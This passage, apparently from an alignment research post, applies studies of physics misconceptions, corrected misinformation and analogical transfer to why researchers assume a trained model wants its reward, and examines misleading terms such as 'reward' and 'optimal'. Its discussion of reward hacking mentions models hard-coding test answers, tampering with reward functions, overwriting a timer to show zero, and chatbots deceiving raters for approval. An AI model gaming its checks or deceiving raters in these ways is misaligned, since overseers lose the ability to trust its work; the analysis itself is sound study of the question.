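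Another question used a yo-yo standing on its edge like a wheel, with its string pulled gently to the right. All six high-school students said it would roll left, while five of the eight preschoolers correctly said right. Yet everyone in the study knew that a block moves in the direction of a push. The older students had presumably learned that pulling on something round makes it spin, and applied this where it gave the wrong answer. Knowledge in pieces can therefore produce errors that are highly predictable in one kind of situation and absent in another.

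Ioannides and Vosniadou could reply that the framework theory is a general background that leaves such details open. diSessa and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that what forces do and how they combine are not minor details for someone learning mechanics. This is a strong objection to the claim that children have a theory of force, but a weaker one to the claim that a few assumptions, such as that motion needs a cause, influence many of their answers.

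Later studies have not settled the matter. Clark and colleagues (2014) report in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* that earlier studies found differences between every city and country compared. Their own study found no difference between two Turkish cities, but answers varied with students' grade level and academic major. Consistency therefore seems to depend partly on who the students are and what they have studied. They also note that both theoretical perspectives have changed since the original studies.

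Neither view has displaced the other. In *Why Do Logically Incompatible Beliefs Seem Psychologically Compatible?*, Shtulman and Young (2019) still describe untrained ideas as theories that support systematic inferences, and cite diSessa for the alternative. They also hold that these theories coexist with scientific ones, so proponents of theory-theory no longer have to claim that learning erases the old idea. diSessa (2002) has criticised research that depicts conceptual change as one naive concept developing into one expert concept.

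### Three readings of the reward-as-goal intuition

Nobody has tested these accounts on alignment researchers, so applying them to the reward-as-goal intuition is conjecture. Each account suggests a different idea of what the intuition consists of.

If the intuition is a single theory, the theory is that training works by giving an agent something it wants. This explains dog training well. The biscuit works because the dog already likes biscuits, and a dog that learned to sit for biscuits will probably take an unguarded one. Applied to a neural network, the theory implies that the network wanted reward from the start, since training could not have changed it otherwise, and that a more capable network will find better ways to get reward. The theory might rest on a framework assumption that successful behaviour needs an aim to explain it, much as children assume that motion needs a force.

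Someone with this theory could also form a synthetic version of the principle. They might believe that models normally come to want their reward, and that goal misgeneralization is a malfunction that sometimes prevents it. This person could describe the CoinRun experiment accurately and still assume that any new model wants its reward unless there is evidence of a malfunction. Similarly, when the Greek ninth-graders learned about gravity, they added it to the force they already believed a thrown stone carried.

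If the intuition is in pieces, there might be at least three of them:

- "Rewards attract" comes from experience with food, pay and praise.
- "What is selected for is what is wanted" comes from cases such as a firm that promotes its best sellers and ends up with managers who love selling.
- "More pressure gives more of the target" is a relative of "more effort begets more result".

Each is right in some settings. More training usually brings a policy closer to the highest reward available in training. The mistake is to conclude that it also moves the policy's objective closer to reward, which did not happen with the coin policy.

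Different descriptions of the same training run might bring different pieces of the mistaken intuition to mind. Someone who has learned to distrust "the agent wants its reward" might still accept "training selects for high-reward models, so a capable enough model will aim at reward". The second claim includes no mention of reward attracting anything, so it may not remind them of the error they know about.

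If the intuition is a category error, the mistake is treating a process made up of many updates as a single agent with an intention. The updates in REINFORCE tend to raise expected reward, but none of them aims at it. Similarly, a population can evolve to be better adapted without any animal trying to adapt. The error is easy to make because the word "agent" is ambiguous.

The comparison with heat is imperfect because a trained policy may be an agent with goals, whereas heat is never a substance. Correcting the category error therefore means no longer treating the training process as an agent, while leaving open whether the policy is one.

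### How the readings differ in their predictions

If the intuition is one theory, a researcher who holds it should make the same error about a game-playing agent, a chatbot trained on human approval and a robot, however someone words the question. If the intuition is in pieces, the researcher's errors should depend on the wording and the setting. They might be right about the game-playing agent, because the case resembles CoinRun, and wrong about the chatbot, because people are so familiar with wanting approval.

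If the category account is right, someone who mistakes a process of many small changes for an agent should tend to do so with evolution too. They would be drawn to what Shtulman and Harrington call a need-based theory, in which evolution guarantees organisms the traits they need to survive. If researchers who reason badly about reward reason well about natural selection, their errors probably don't come from a general difficulty with such processes.

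The accounts also differ on how people recover. Someone who replaces the theory should improve on every kind of problem, though Vosniadou would expect a long period of compromises beforehand. Learning the right category should also correct many errors, perhaps quickly. If the intuition is in pieces, people would have to correct it case by case, and a lesson about the coin might not help them reason about the chatbot. They also wouldn't need to discard the pieces. In *Unlearning Aristotelian Physics* (1982), diSessa proposed that intuitive knowledge can be part of how even experts represent abstract ideas. An expert on training could keep the idea that "more pressure gives more of the target" and apply it only to the training score.

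The comments on Turner's essay hint at both patterns. The reviewer for whom the idea suddenly clicked describes something like revising the whole intuition at once, while the commenter who saw the idea fail to spread to other reasoning describes something closer to correcting it case by case. Neither remark is detailed enough to show how the intuition is organised.

Researchers' general statements about reward may also make their thinking look more unified than it is. diSessa and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Anderson and colleagues that varied features such as mass and speed across physics problems. Students' predictions depended heavily on the situation, while their explanations stayed fairly consistent. If alignment researchers are similar, we would learn more about how they think from their forecasts about particular models than from their definitions.

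diSessa and colleagues also limited their own account. They developed it for subjects in which people have rich everyday experience, such as pushing and throwing, and they were less sure that it applied to ideas about the shape of the Earth. Everyone has long experience of rewards, but nobody has everyday experience of adjusting a network's weights. Knowledge in pieces may therefore fit errors about what an agent wants better than errors about how an update works.

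A researcher who reasons correctly about game agents and wrongly about chatbots might have a compromise theory, for example that simple systems learn stand-ins for the reward and capable ones learn to want the reward itself. Or the two problems might bring different hunches to mind. As the dispute over force shows, a critic who already knows the researcher's answers can usually find a theory to fit them. The critic would have better evidence if they wrote the theory down first and it then correctly predicted what the researcher said about a third kind of system.

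## Why does a known principle go unused on a new problem?

Someone pulls sideways on a box with a force of 30 newtons, and the box stays at rest on a rough floor. Physics students can usually work out how much friction acts on it. The box isn't moving, so the forces on it must balance, and friction must also be 30 newtons, however rough the floor is. *Intuitive or rational?* (Kryjevskaia, Heron and Heckler, 2021) describes what happens when an instructor then shows the same students two identical boxes on floors of different roughness. Someone pulls each box equally hard, and neither moves. Many students now answer that the rougher floor exerts more friction, although the argument they gave minutes or even seconds earlier shows that it doesn't.

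Roughness does determine how hard someone can pull before a box slides. Suppose each box weighs 100 newtons and the coefficients of static friction, which measure how well the surfaces grip, are 0.4 and 0.6. The floors can resist pulls of up to 40 and 60 newtons. A pull of 30 newtons is below both limits, so each floor supplies 30 newtons of friction.

Physics education researchers use pairs like this as screening and target questions. The screening question checks that a student has the principle, and the target question needs the same principle but tempts the student away from it. *Exploring and supporting student reasoning in physics by leveraging dual-process theories* (Speirs, Stetzer and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research in which about 83% of students answered the screening question about friction correctly. Of those who reasoned correctly on it, more than 20% then relied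 on roughness in the target question. Turner says some alignment researchers do the same thing, but for the students there is a record of both answers.

### A first answer and a poor check

Kryjevskaia and colleagues explain the switch with dual-process theories, which divide thinking into a fast, automatic process and a slow, deliberate one. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Most people can work this out, but many don't try until they learn that 10 cents is wrong.

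In the friction problem, the diagram gives a coefficient for each floor, which brings to mind the idea that rougher surfaces cause more friction. A student who feels confident in it may answer without checking. Others check by looking for support, and find it in a formula that multiplies the coefficient by the force pressing the surfaces together, though for a box at rest this gives only the maximum possible friction. One student gave the correct argument, that friction should be the same on both boxes because neither moves, but rejected it because the formula gave a different result.

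More time therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer. Alignment researchers may spend a week on an essay, but if they draw their conclusion from the reward-as-goal intuition on the first day, they could spend the rest of the week finding arguments for it.

It is hard to tell from a wrong answer whether someone checked it badly or didn't check it at all. Rosen and Stetzer, in *Autonomous or analytical*, designed a version of the two-box question to distinguish the two. Not every correct answer comes from slowly correcting a mistaken one. Voudouri, Bago and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow*, note that recent findings have begun to challenge the view that sound reasoning requires such correction. Kryjevskaia and colleagues expect an experienced physicist to think of balanced forces first and ignore the coefficients. An alignment researcher who has used the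 principle often enough may likewise have no mistaken first answer to correct.

### Supporting the right answer or refuting the wrong one

Speirs and colleagues used a dual-process theory in which people consider one idea at a time and look for another only when they become dissatisfied with it. If so, giving someone who already has a wrong answer more information in favour of the right one should help little. Information against their answer should help more, provided they know enough to replace it.

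Speirs and colleagues tested the part about supporting information with a graph of two cars' positions over time. Students had to say when the cars had the same speed. Speed is the slope of the line, and the slopes match at time A. But the lines cross at time B, when the cars are in the same place, and the crossing draws attention. One group of 158 students answered an ordinary multiple-choice question. Another 149 built an argument from a list of statements they knew were all true, including that velocity is the slope of a position graph and that the slopes are the same at time A.

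The list raised the share of correct answers from 44% to 57%, but the share of students who chose the crossing barely changed, from 30% to 29%. Most of the improvement came from fewer students answering that the speeds were never equal. All the students also got two screening questions about reading speed from a graph. Of the 122 students who had the list and passed both, 22% still chose the crossing.

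A little over half of the students who chose time B, where the lines cross, included at least one of the correct statements supporting time A in their argument. One wrote that velocity is the slope of the graph and then concluded that the velocities were the same where the lines crossed. Similarly, an alignment researcher could explain the difference between base and mesa-objectives and then conclude that a model wants its reward.

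The researchers repeated the test with the same graph relabelled for potential energy, electric potential and magnetic flux. Even among students who had the list and had passed the screening questions, between 17% and 34% chose the crossing across the four subjects. The list helped considerably with electric potential, where that share fell from 45% to 21%. Speirs and colleagues were unsure why, but speculated that students have less everyday experience of electric potential than of motion and so rely more on the statements in front of them.

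To test refutation, the researchers used the two-box problem again. This time every student built an argument from a list, but some lists included an extra sentence saying that the coefficient of static friction was irrelevant to the problem. Among students who had answered the screening question correctly and for the right reason, the sentence raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 90%. Among the other students, 39% answered correctly without the sentence and 41% with it.

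This result suggests that many students knew the principle and needed only a reason to doubt their first answer, while students who didn't know it had no way to find a better one. But each of the four groups had only about 40 students, and the difference between a gain of 30 points and a gain of two is about twice its standard error. The sentence also came close to identifying the answer to discard. And since the researchers tested supporting information on graphs and refutation on friction, some of the contrast may come from the problems. Speirs and colleagues did not claim that one such sentence would prevent similar mistakes later.

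If the finding applies to alignment researchers, someone who already understands the principle may benefit less from hearing it again than from an objection to the particular inference, such as "Developers trained this chatbot on approval, but that does not show that it wants approval." The objection should do little for someone who has only memorized the principle's wording. Refutation texts apply the same idea at greater length by stating a misconception and explaining why it is wrong.

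Another reason a correct explanation may not be enough is that the people who most need it may get the least from it. In *Investigating student ability to follow reasoning chains* (Lindsey, Stetzer and colleagues, 2023), students answered a physics question, read another student's argument without its conclusion, and chose the conclusion that followed. On most tasks they could follow arguments that contained common mistakes, but they were much better at following a correct argument if they had already reasoned correctly themselves. This may be because stronger students follow all correct physics more easily. Either way, the result fits van Merwijk's view that explanations of the principle often fail to convey it.

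Making people argue for a different answer can also get them past their first one. In *Supporting student construction of alternative lines of reasoning* (Mays, Stetzer and Lindsey, 2021), students built arguments for both time A and time B on the graph of the two cars, then answered again. Among the 198 who had passed the screening questions, correct answers rose from 83% to 91%. No comparison group answered twice without the exercise, so some of the improvement may have come from the second try.

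However, people can give better answers without understanding the subject better. Gette, Kryjevskaia and colleagues (2018), in *Probing student reasoning approaches through the lens of dual-process theories*, studied a buoyancy problem that has an appealing wrong answer. When they changed the instruction to remove that appeal, students performed significantly better, but their understanding of buoyancy did not improve. A question about a trained model could similarly become easier if its wording no longer suggested that the model wants reward, but someone who answered it correctly might still make the mistake on the next problem.

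### Remembering a correction and reasoning against it

People sometimes hear that a claim is false, remember the correction, and keep drawing conclusions from the claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, studied it by giving 61 students a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. In one version, an early report placed oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet near a short circuit, and a later one corrected this. The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

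Students who had read the correction drew an average of 3.4 inferences based on the paint and gas, compared with 3.9 among students who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet 80% of the students who had read the correction recalled it. Another group, which read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas, averaged just 1.1 such inferences. Students therefore kept using the false report because it explained the fire, not merely because they had paint and gas in mind.

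When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and gas from the false report. Students mentioned these materials far more often when they had to explain details such as toxic fumes. Asking people directly whether they believe a corrected claim can therefore fail to show that it still affects their reasoning.

In a second experiment, with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert tested whether another cause would help. Some of the students who read the correction also learned that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson. The table shows the average number of inferences based on paint and gas, and how often students mentioned the materials directly.

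| What students read | Inferences | Direct mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, with no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson, with no mention of paint and gas | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The correction alone barely changed the students' inferences, but a correction that also gave another cause, arson, removed most of the effect. Better memory cannot explain this, because 75% of the students who also read about arson recalled the correction, compared with 95% of those who read only the correction. However, the students who read about arson still mentioned the paint and gas nearly as often as the others.

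Corrected misinformation probably influences people less than Johnson and Seifert's early work suggested. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, repeated one of their 1994 experiments online with 44 French speakers, who divided points among possible answers to six questions. People who had read the false report and its correction gave answers based on the report 21.7 points out of 60, while those who had never read the report gave them 15.8. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original 1.52. Knowing about this effect only partly protects people from it. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people given a detailed warning about the effect relied less on outdated information but did not stop altogether.

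The intuition that reward is a model's goal also offers a simple explanation of why the model performs well in training and why it might cheat. A researcher who learns only that reward is not necessarily the goal loses this explanation without gaining another, and may fall back on it when a model does something puzzling. Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions, offers a replacement. If the warehouse results carry over, researchers who have learned that account should make fewer mistakes than those who remember only that "reward is not the optimization target". The results may not carry over, though, because the students were revising a single fact about a fire minutes after reading it, whereas researchers may have relied on the intuition for years.

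### Failing to notice that the principle applies

People can also miss an answer they know even when they have no wrong answer in mind. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before trying the puzzle, some people read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it were mined so that a large force would set off the mines but a small group would not. The general divided the army into small groups and sent them along all the roads at once.

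Pedone et al. (2001) summarise these experiments and Gick and Holyoak's 1983 follow-ups. About 10% of people who had read no story found the solution. Among people who had read a story about a general, which was very unlike the medical problem, about 30% found the solution without help, and roughly another 50% found it after a hint to use the story. So about half of the people could apply the story but had not thought to. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the 1980 study and also found that people who received a hint did significantly better.

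One of Gick and Holyoak's participants had suggested using weak rays over time, but doubted that this would work. When the experimenter mentioned the story, the participant recalled that the general had split up the army, and then proposed rays from several directions. A hint helped less when the story was harder to apply. In another version, the general used a single road that had been left open. One participant matched the fortress to the tumour and the roads to the surrounding tissue, and concluded that the doctor needed an open route. But she could not think of one, although the oesophagus leads to the stomach.

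Gick and Holyoak found in 1983 that explicitly stating the underlying principle alongside a single story did not help much. Later experimenters found that people did not transfer the solution at all when the tumour problem came six minutes after the stories and in a different context.

Similarly, a researcher who can explain why a game-playing agent ran past a coin might need a reminder that the principle also applies to a chatbot, and would still have to work out what corresponds to the coin. The comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty, because a fortress and a tumour have little in common on the surface, while the agent and the chatbot are both trained models. Alignment researchers also usually learn the principle as a general claim about training, not just from one story.

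### Fragmented belief

Some philosophers doubt that a person always has a single set of beliefs. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled having believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis thought they belonged to separate fragments, each consistent, that guided his thinking on different occasions. Robert Stalnaker developed a similar idea in *Inquiry* (1984), in which a person may have several separate belief states, each tied to different kinds of action.

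Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have proposed describing a mind by a table that lists what information the person can access for each purpose. For example, a person may fail to think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet immediately confirm that "dreamt" is one. They can access the information to check the answer but not to find it. A researcher's table might similarly list the principle for defining a mesa-objective but not for forecasting what a chatbot will do.

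If information is available to a researcher for some purposes and not others, the question of whether they really believe the principle may have no single answer. This is another reason Turner and Hubinger could both be right.

Aaron Norby objected in *Against Fragmentation* (2014) that fragmentation accounts only redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. If someone uses a fact on Monday and overlooks it on Tuesday, we can say that it was in Monday's fragment and not in Tuesday's, but we could give the same kind of explanation whatever the person did. This is a good objection to treating fragmentation as a cause, since Elga and Rayo's table could record any pattern of success and failure. To predict which entries will be missing, we need a psychological mechanism, such as people's failure to notice that a story applies. Fragmentation is still useful as a description, because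 it does not commit us to saying that someone who contradicts the principle never believed it.

### What errors would each mechanism produce?

The psychological mechanisms predict different errors. No one has tested these predictions on alignment researchers, although paired questions could do so.

| Mechanism | Where errors should be most common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| People accept their first answer unchecked. | Quick replies to questions that suggest the model wants reward | More time, or a reason to doubt the answer |
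| People check their first answer but defend it. | Long arguments as well as quick replies, sometimes with correct statements of the principle | An objection to that particular inference |
| People reason from a claim they know to be false because it explains something. | Explanations of a model's behaviour, more than direct questions about reward | Another explanation of what training did |
| People do not notice that the principle applies. | Problems unlike those from which they learned it | A reminder of the principle |

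The people Turner described, who cite the principle once someone points out a mistake, resemble the students who remembered the correction about the warehouse. The senior researcher who acknowledged an error is harder to classify, because a challenge can both remind someone of the principle and give them a reason to doubt their answer.

People who overlook the fortress story give different wrong answers to the tumour problem, such as operating or sending rays down the throat, whereas students misled by the coefficients mostly make the same mistake. So if researchers who overlook the principle nearly always conclude that a model will seek reward, something besides failing to notice that the principle applies must be drawing them towards that answer. The published complaints cannot show whether this is so, because Turner and van Merwijk were mainly looking for errors in that direction. A fair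 count would also include the opposite mistake of concluding from the principle alone that a model will not seek reward.

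## How much of the intuition is carried by words such as reward and goal?

If researchers who overlook the principle nearly always make the same mistake, the field's vocabulary may be part of the reason. In ordinary English, a reward is something its recipient wants. Researchers who know that reward is only a multiplier in the update rule still have to use the words "reward", "objectives" and "agents" whenever they discuss training.

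### McDermott's complaint

AI researchers were arguing about suggestive names long before alignment was a field. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) objected to programmers who named parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the paper focused on three mistakes by AI researchers, including these "wishful mnemonics".

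In most programming, it helps to name code after its purpose, because everyone knows what the job is and how to do it. But a programmer trying to make a program understand language is attempting something nobody has yet done. Calling the main loop UNDERSTAND assumes that the attempt has succeeded, and McDermott thought this would mislead the programmer most of all. He advised programmers to call the loop G0034 and see whether they could convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding. A name that described the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, would also do. He also criticised the name CONTEXTS for the multiple databases in Conniver, a programming language he had helped design, because it made understanding a sentence in context sound easy.

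In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner (2024) quoted McDermott at length and extended the complaint to about twenty current terms, including "reward", "agent", "utility" and even "training". He accepted that some are useful and that researchers need some to communicate. But he thought they distorted people's thinking anyway, and he urged researchers to replace them at least in their private thoughts. He estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games".

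New vocabulary has its own risks. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a post about McDermott's phrase, discusses Philip Agre's observation that a new technical method often arrives with a new way of talking. This makes it hard to tell a real advance from an attractive story. Van Merwijk had a similar doubt about Turner's account of reward.

Alignment researchers mostly inherited their wishful names, unlike McDermott's programmers, who chose their own. As one commenter on Turner's essay pointed out, the terms came from mainstream AI research, and the alignment community's failure was to accept them uncritically. Researchers can still follow McDermott's advice by calling the reward r and then testing whether the model pursues r. Højmark and colleagues ran this kind of test when they changed what models believed about their graders.

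### Reward, objective and optimal

The table rewrites three ordinary sentences about training so that they no longer suggest anything about what the model wants.

| Usual wording | Unwarranted inference | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| The model received a reward. | The model liked it and wants more. | The algorithm used a positive number to strengthen what the model had just done. |
| The objective is human approval. | The model makes choices in order to win approval. | The algorithm updates the model using people's approval ratings. |
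| Training finds the optimal policy. | In any situation, the model will do whatever earns the most reward. | Training continued until the updates barely changed the policy. |

Replacing "reward" with neutral wording shows that the argument skips a step. "The model got a reward, so it will want more" sounds reasonable, but "the algorithm multiplied the update by 1, so the model will want more 1s" does not. Turner preferred "reinforcement", which he thought imperfect but much better than "reward".

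"Objective" can mean either the function that training uses or something that strongly controls the model's choices. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Hubinger defended the word, arguing that reward functions often are structured as objectives and that anyone with access to AIXI could build a reward maximiser directly. Turner replied that AIXI and other hard-coded planners were exceptions, and that calling reward a "base objective" had set the discussion off in a strange direction. Van Merwijk also defended the word, arguing that a training objective can encode the task people have in mind. That use is reasonable, but the objective is then the developers', and calling it "the developers' objective" avoids implying anything about the model.

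"Optimal" has an exact meaning in reinforcement learning, where an optimal policy earns the highest possible expected reward. But it is a mistake to predict a trained model's behaviour by asking what an optimal policy would do. An optimal policy for collecting coins would go left when the coin was on the left, but the trained coin policy usually went right.

Turner suggested thinking of a trained policy as "equilibrated" under its updates. A commenter answered that machine-learning researchers already say "converged". Another participant disliked that word because it seemed to imply that training inevitably reaches the optimal policy. The commenter explained that convergence only means approaching some limit, which need not be the best or only one, and the participant agreed. So people can read unintended implications into even a term with a precise mathematical definition.

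### How "reward hacking" nearly misled Turner

In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined "reward hacking" broadly enough to include two different behaviours. One is specification gaming, or satisfying the literal instructions for a task in a way its designers did not intend, such as by hard-coding the answers to a test. The other is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. A model might do this through reward tampering, such as overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number, or by searching for whatever input scores highest on the unaltered function.

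By 2025, language models were gaming specifications often. Turner himself found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut corners more than any other deployed model he had used. Because people called this reward hacking, they asked him whether reward was the optimization target after all. Their question suggests the following argument:

1. Language models often engage in reward hacking.
2. A model that engages in reward hacking is trying to get reward for its own sake.
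3. Language models are therefore often trying to get reward for its own sake.

The evidence for the first statement came almost entirely from specification gaming, while the second statement holds only for the other behaviour. Only the shared phrase connects them, so the conclusion no longer follows if we replace that phrase in the first statement with "specification gaming".

Turner almost accepted the conclusion and drafted a post conceding that some predictions in his 2022 essay had been wrong, but something about it bothered him. Eventually he remembered that the essay was about agents that value the reward signal, not specification gaming. He thought that if everyone had been saying "models sure are specification gaming a lot", he would not have been tempted to concede, and would probably have posted a short clarification instead of an essay.

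Turner offers some evidence that he did not reinterpret his 2022 essay to avoid admitting an error. After he published it, the alignment researcher John Wentworth complained that Turner had described how to train an AI to care about diamonds without explaining why the AI wouldn't game its specification. Turner did not cite the essay in reply, though he says he is well known for citing it. The essay also defines a reward optimizer in terms of preferring reward to the task, which supports his reading.

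This is probably the clearest case of a word misleading someone about reward, because Turner wrote the essay himself and could be expected to remember its claims. But the evidence is his own recollection, and he can only guess what he would have thought if people had used another term. The confusion also came from a phrase with two definitions, which is a different problem from a word with pleasant associations. Better names for the two behaviours would have prevented the confusion even if both names had included "reward".

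Separate names for specification gaming and tampering don't settle every case, either. One commenter described a model that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero, which could count as either. Another commenter proposed classifying such cases by where the model intervened in the causal chain leading to the reward. On that approach, the timer is an input to the reward function, much like a camera, so the model gamed its specification. The commenter accepted that some cases would still be borderline.

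### Does wording cause the mistake?

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for models were common and becoming more so in work on language models. This shows how often researchers meet such language, but not whether it changes their conclusions. They might also be using more of it because the models now behave more like people.

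Research on physics teaching suggests one way the word "reward" could shape intuition. David Brookes and Eugenia Etkina (2007) studied how physicists and students talk and write about quantum mechanics. They proposed that students take physicists' metaphors too literally and infer what kind of thing a concept is from the grammar of physicists' sentences. Someone who hears that an agent "gets" reward might similarly put reward in the same category as food or money. But Brookes and Etkina used language to explain errors that students already made, and didn't test whether the language caused them.

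The evidence about purpose in biology has a similar gap. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston varied how much time scientists had to judge purpose-based explanations but not the language in which they had learned science, so the study can't show that talk of purpose produced the intuition.

To show that wording affects people's answers, researchers have to change the wording and compare the answers. Gette and colleagues improved students' answers about buoyancy by rewording an instruction, but when diSessa and colleagues asked about a "push or pull" instead of a "force", few answers changed. A new word may make no difference if people connect it with the same idea. Replacing "reward" with "reinforcement" could fail for this reason with anyone who associates "reinforcement" with giving treats to animals.

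Turner's evidence about alignment researchers comes from conversations. He said he had repeatedly seen people use words he considered bad, talked with them, and found mistakes in their reasoning that matched the words. Even if he judged every conversation correctly, the mistakes could have led to the words, because people who already think models want reward will naturally describe them that way. He also did not describe a comparison with people who chose their words carefully. If they made the same mistakes equally often, the words would not be the cause.

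No experiment has tested whether different wording changes alignment researchers' forecasts. Vocabulary also may not explain the whole intuition. The argument "Training selects for high-scoring models, so a capable model will aim for a high score" doesn't use the words "reward", "goal" or "agent", yet many people would find it as convincing as the usual version.

### Objections to correcting people's vocabulary

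In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner also wrote that "subtle word games" account for much of the argument that AI poses a risk of accidents. The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the terms are suggestive and that this is bad, though he thought people could overcome it by working with the terms in a technical setting. He rejected the larger claim, arguing that suggestive terms are not evidence that the arguments depend on them. Turner replied that he believed the claim but had not meant the essay to support it.

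Greenblatt proposed a test using Cotra's threat model, which Ngo had earlier asked Turner about. He said the argument still works if we replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement in an online RL context". The reply, evidently from Turner, was that Cotra relied heavily on the word, and that without it she would find it harder to justify focusing on particular long-term goals.

Greenblatt's substitution test can show which arguments depend on the word "reward." "The model was trained on reward, so it will pursue reward" becomes "The model was trained on whatever resulted in reinforcement, so it will pursue that." For the coin policy, reinforcement came from getting the coin, but every rewarded trip also went to the right, so the new sentence doesn't identify a single goal. The selection argument depends less on the word. If thinking about what produces reinforcement leads to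 more reinforcement, training will strengthen that thinking, whatever we call it. Greenblatt thought Cotra's argument didn't depend on the word either, since she had considered a range of things correlated with reward, but he acknowledged that the word might make her argument seem stronger than it was.

Another commenter objected that people who use a term correctly should not have to defend it. The commenter uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average over a probability distribution, not the anticipation of a conscious mind. They were confident they could also say "the purpose of RL is to maximise reward" without being confused, but felt they would be "walking on eggshells" if they talked to Turner. They suggested policing arguments instead of language. If someone uses a term to reach a wrong conclusion, a critic can restate the argument in other words and point to the mistake. Until then,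 the critic should assume the speaker understands the term.

Turner said that he generally waited for a mistake in the reasoning before criticising the words. He had recently had a long conversation about reward functions and optimal policies in which both people used those terms. But he still regarded misleading language as evidence of confusion, and he worried that it would mislead some new researchers. Another commenter had met such confusions mostly among junior people, and much less often among senior researchers or people who had worked extensively with real models, which suggests that Turner was right to focus on newcomers. If that experience is typical, waiting for a mistake in the reasoning may work well between experienced colleagues, but introductory material needs more careful wording.

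Careful wording also takes effort. Turner's substitute for "utility" is 33 words long. One commenter warned that thinking in such long phrases would use up working memory that people need for new ideas. Turner agreed that his replacements were impractical in conversation, but thought that with use the mind could compress a long phrase into a single concept. Keeping the old words takes effort too. Another commenter followed arguments by tracking both what the speaker probably meant and what the words would mean if the commenter had used them, and could hardly do this when tired.

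A precise substitute can also hide uncertainty. Turner suggested replacing "optimal" with a phrase about actions that maximise expected utility, given the beliefs we attribute to the agent. A commenter asked whether a utility function is the right way to model an agent, and whether we can reliably say what it believes. We don't know, and the longer phrase makes it sound as if we do. Replacing "the model's goal" with "the computations that reward strengthened" would create the same problem. That phrase describes what training did, but leaves open whether the model has a goal and, if so, what it is.

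### Checking an example and naming the target

Wentworth recommended asking for a concrete example instead of a definition. He thought people usually define a term like "optimization pressure" in a way that doesn't match how they use it, even when their use makes sense. He imagined someone claiming that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world" and giving the example of a powerful AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, so it would try to turn any unused resources into shoes. A listener can then object to a particular part of the story, for instance by asking whether anything like current AI would want things that way. When reading, Wentworth keeps at least one example in mind and checks whether the argument holds for it.

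Suppose someone argues that a chatbot trained on approval will deceive people to get their approval. Their example is a chatbot that summarises reports, with people rating each summary. The raters approved of accurate summaries and also of confident ones. When the person concludes that the chatbot wants approval, a listener can ask why it did not learn to be accurate or to sound confident instead. The example has to include a case where these aims would lead to different summaries, such as a confident mistake that the raters would miss. If the listener considers only summaries that are accurate, confident and approved of, all three explanations fit and the listener won't notice the faulty step.

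One commenter found that telling people to create concrete examples did not work very well, even after showing them how. Many of their examples contained suggestive terms of their own, and readers sometimes mistook an incidental detail for the general point.

In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Ngo suggests a approach that requires less effort, which is to distinguish the learning algorithm's optimization target from the policy's and avoid mentioning the target of the "RL agent", a term that could mean either. He disliked the essay's title because it implied that there was only one target. With his wording, "reward is the algorithm's target" is a fair description of training, but the claim that reward is also the policy's target needs evidence.

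The distinction is short enough to use in conversation, and it would have helped in the exchange between Turner and Bengio, where a commenter suspected that they were talking about different targets. But "the policy's target" can suggest that every policy has one, when the coin policy only weighs two features. Ngo predicted that reinforcement-learning researchers would give broadly sensible answers if questioned in these terms. Such answers could mean that they had understood the principle all along, or that the question had supplied a distinction they would lose once they went back to talking about agents.

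## Do refutation texts work, and on what kinds of question?

A writer can correct a mistaken idea with what education researchers call a refutation text, instead of avoiding words that suggest the idea. The writer states the misconception, says that it is wrong, and gives the correct idea, usually with an explanation. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives an example about the peregrine falcon. Many people believe that the falcon is on the US government's list of endangered and threatened species. This is not true, because the last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

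An expository text, the usual kind in textbooks, would report only what happened in 1999. Most experiments on refutation compare a refutation text with an expository text on the same subject, so they test whether mentioning the misconception helps.

### How a refutation might work

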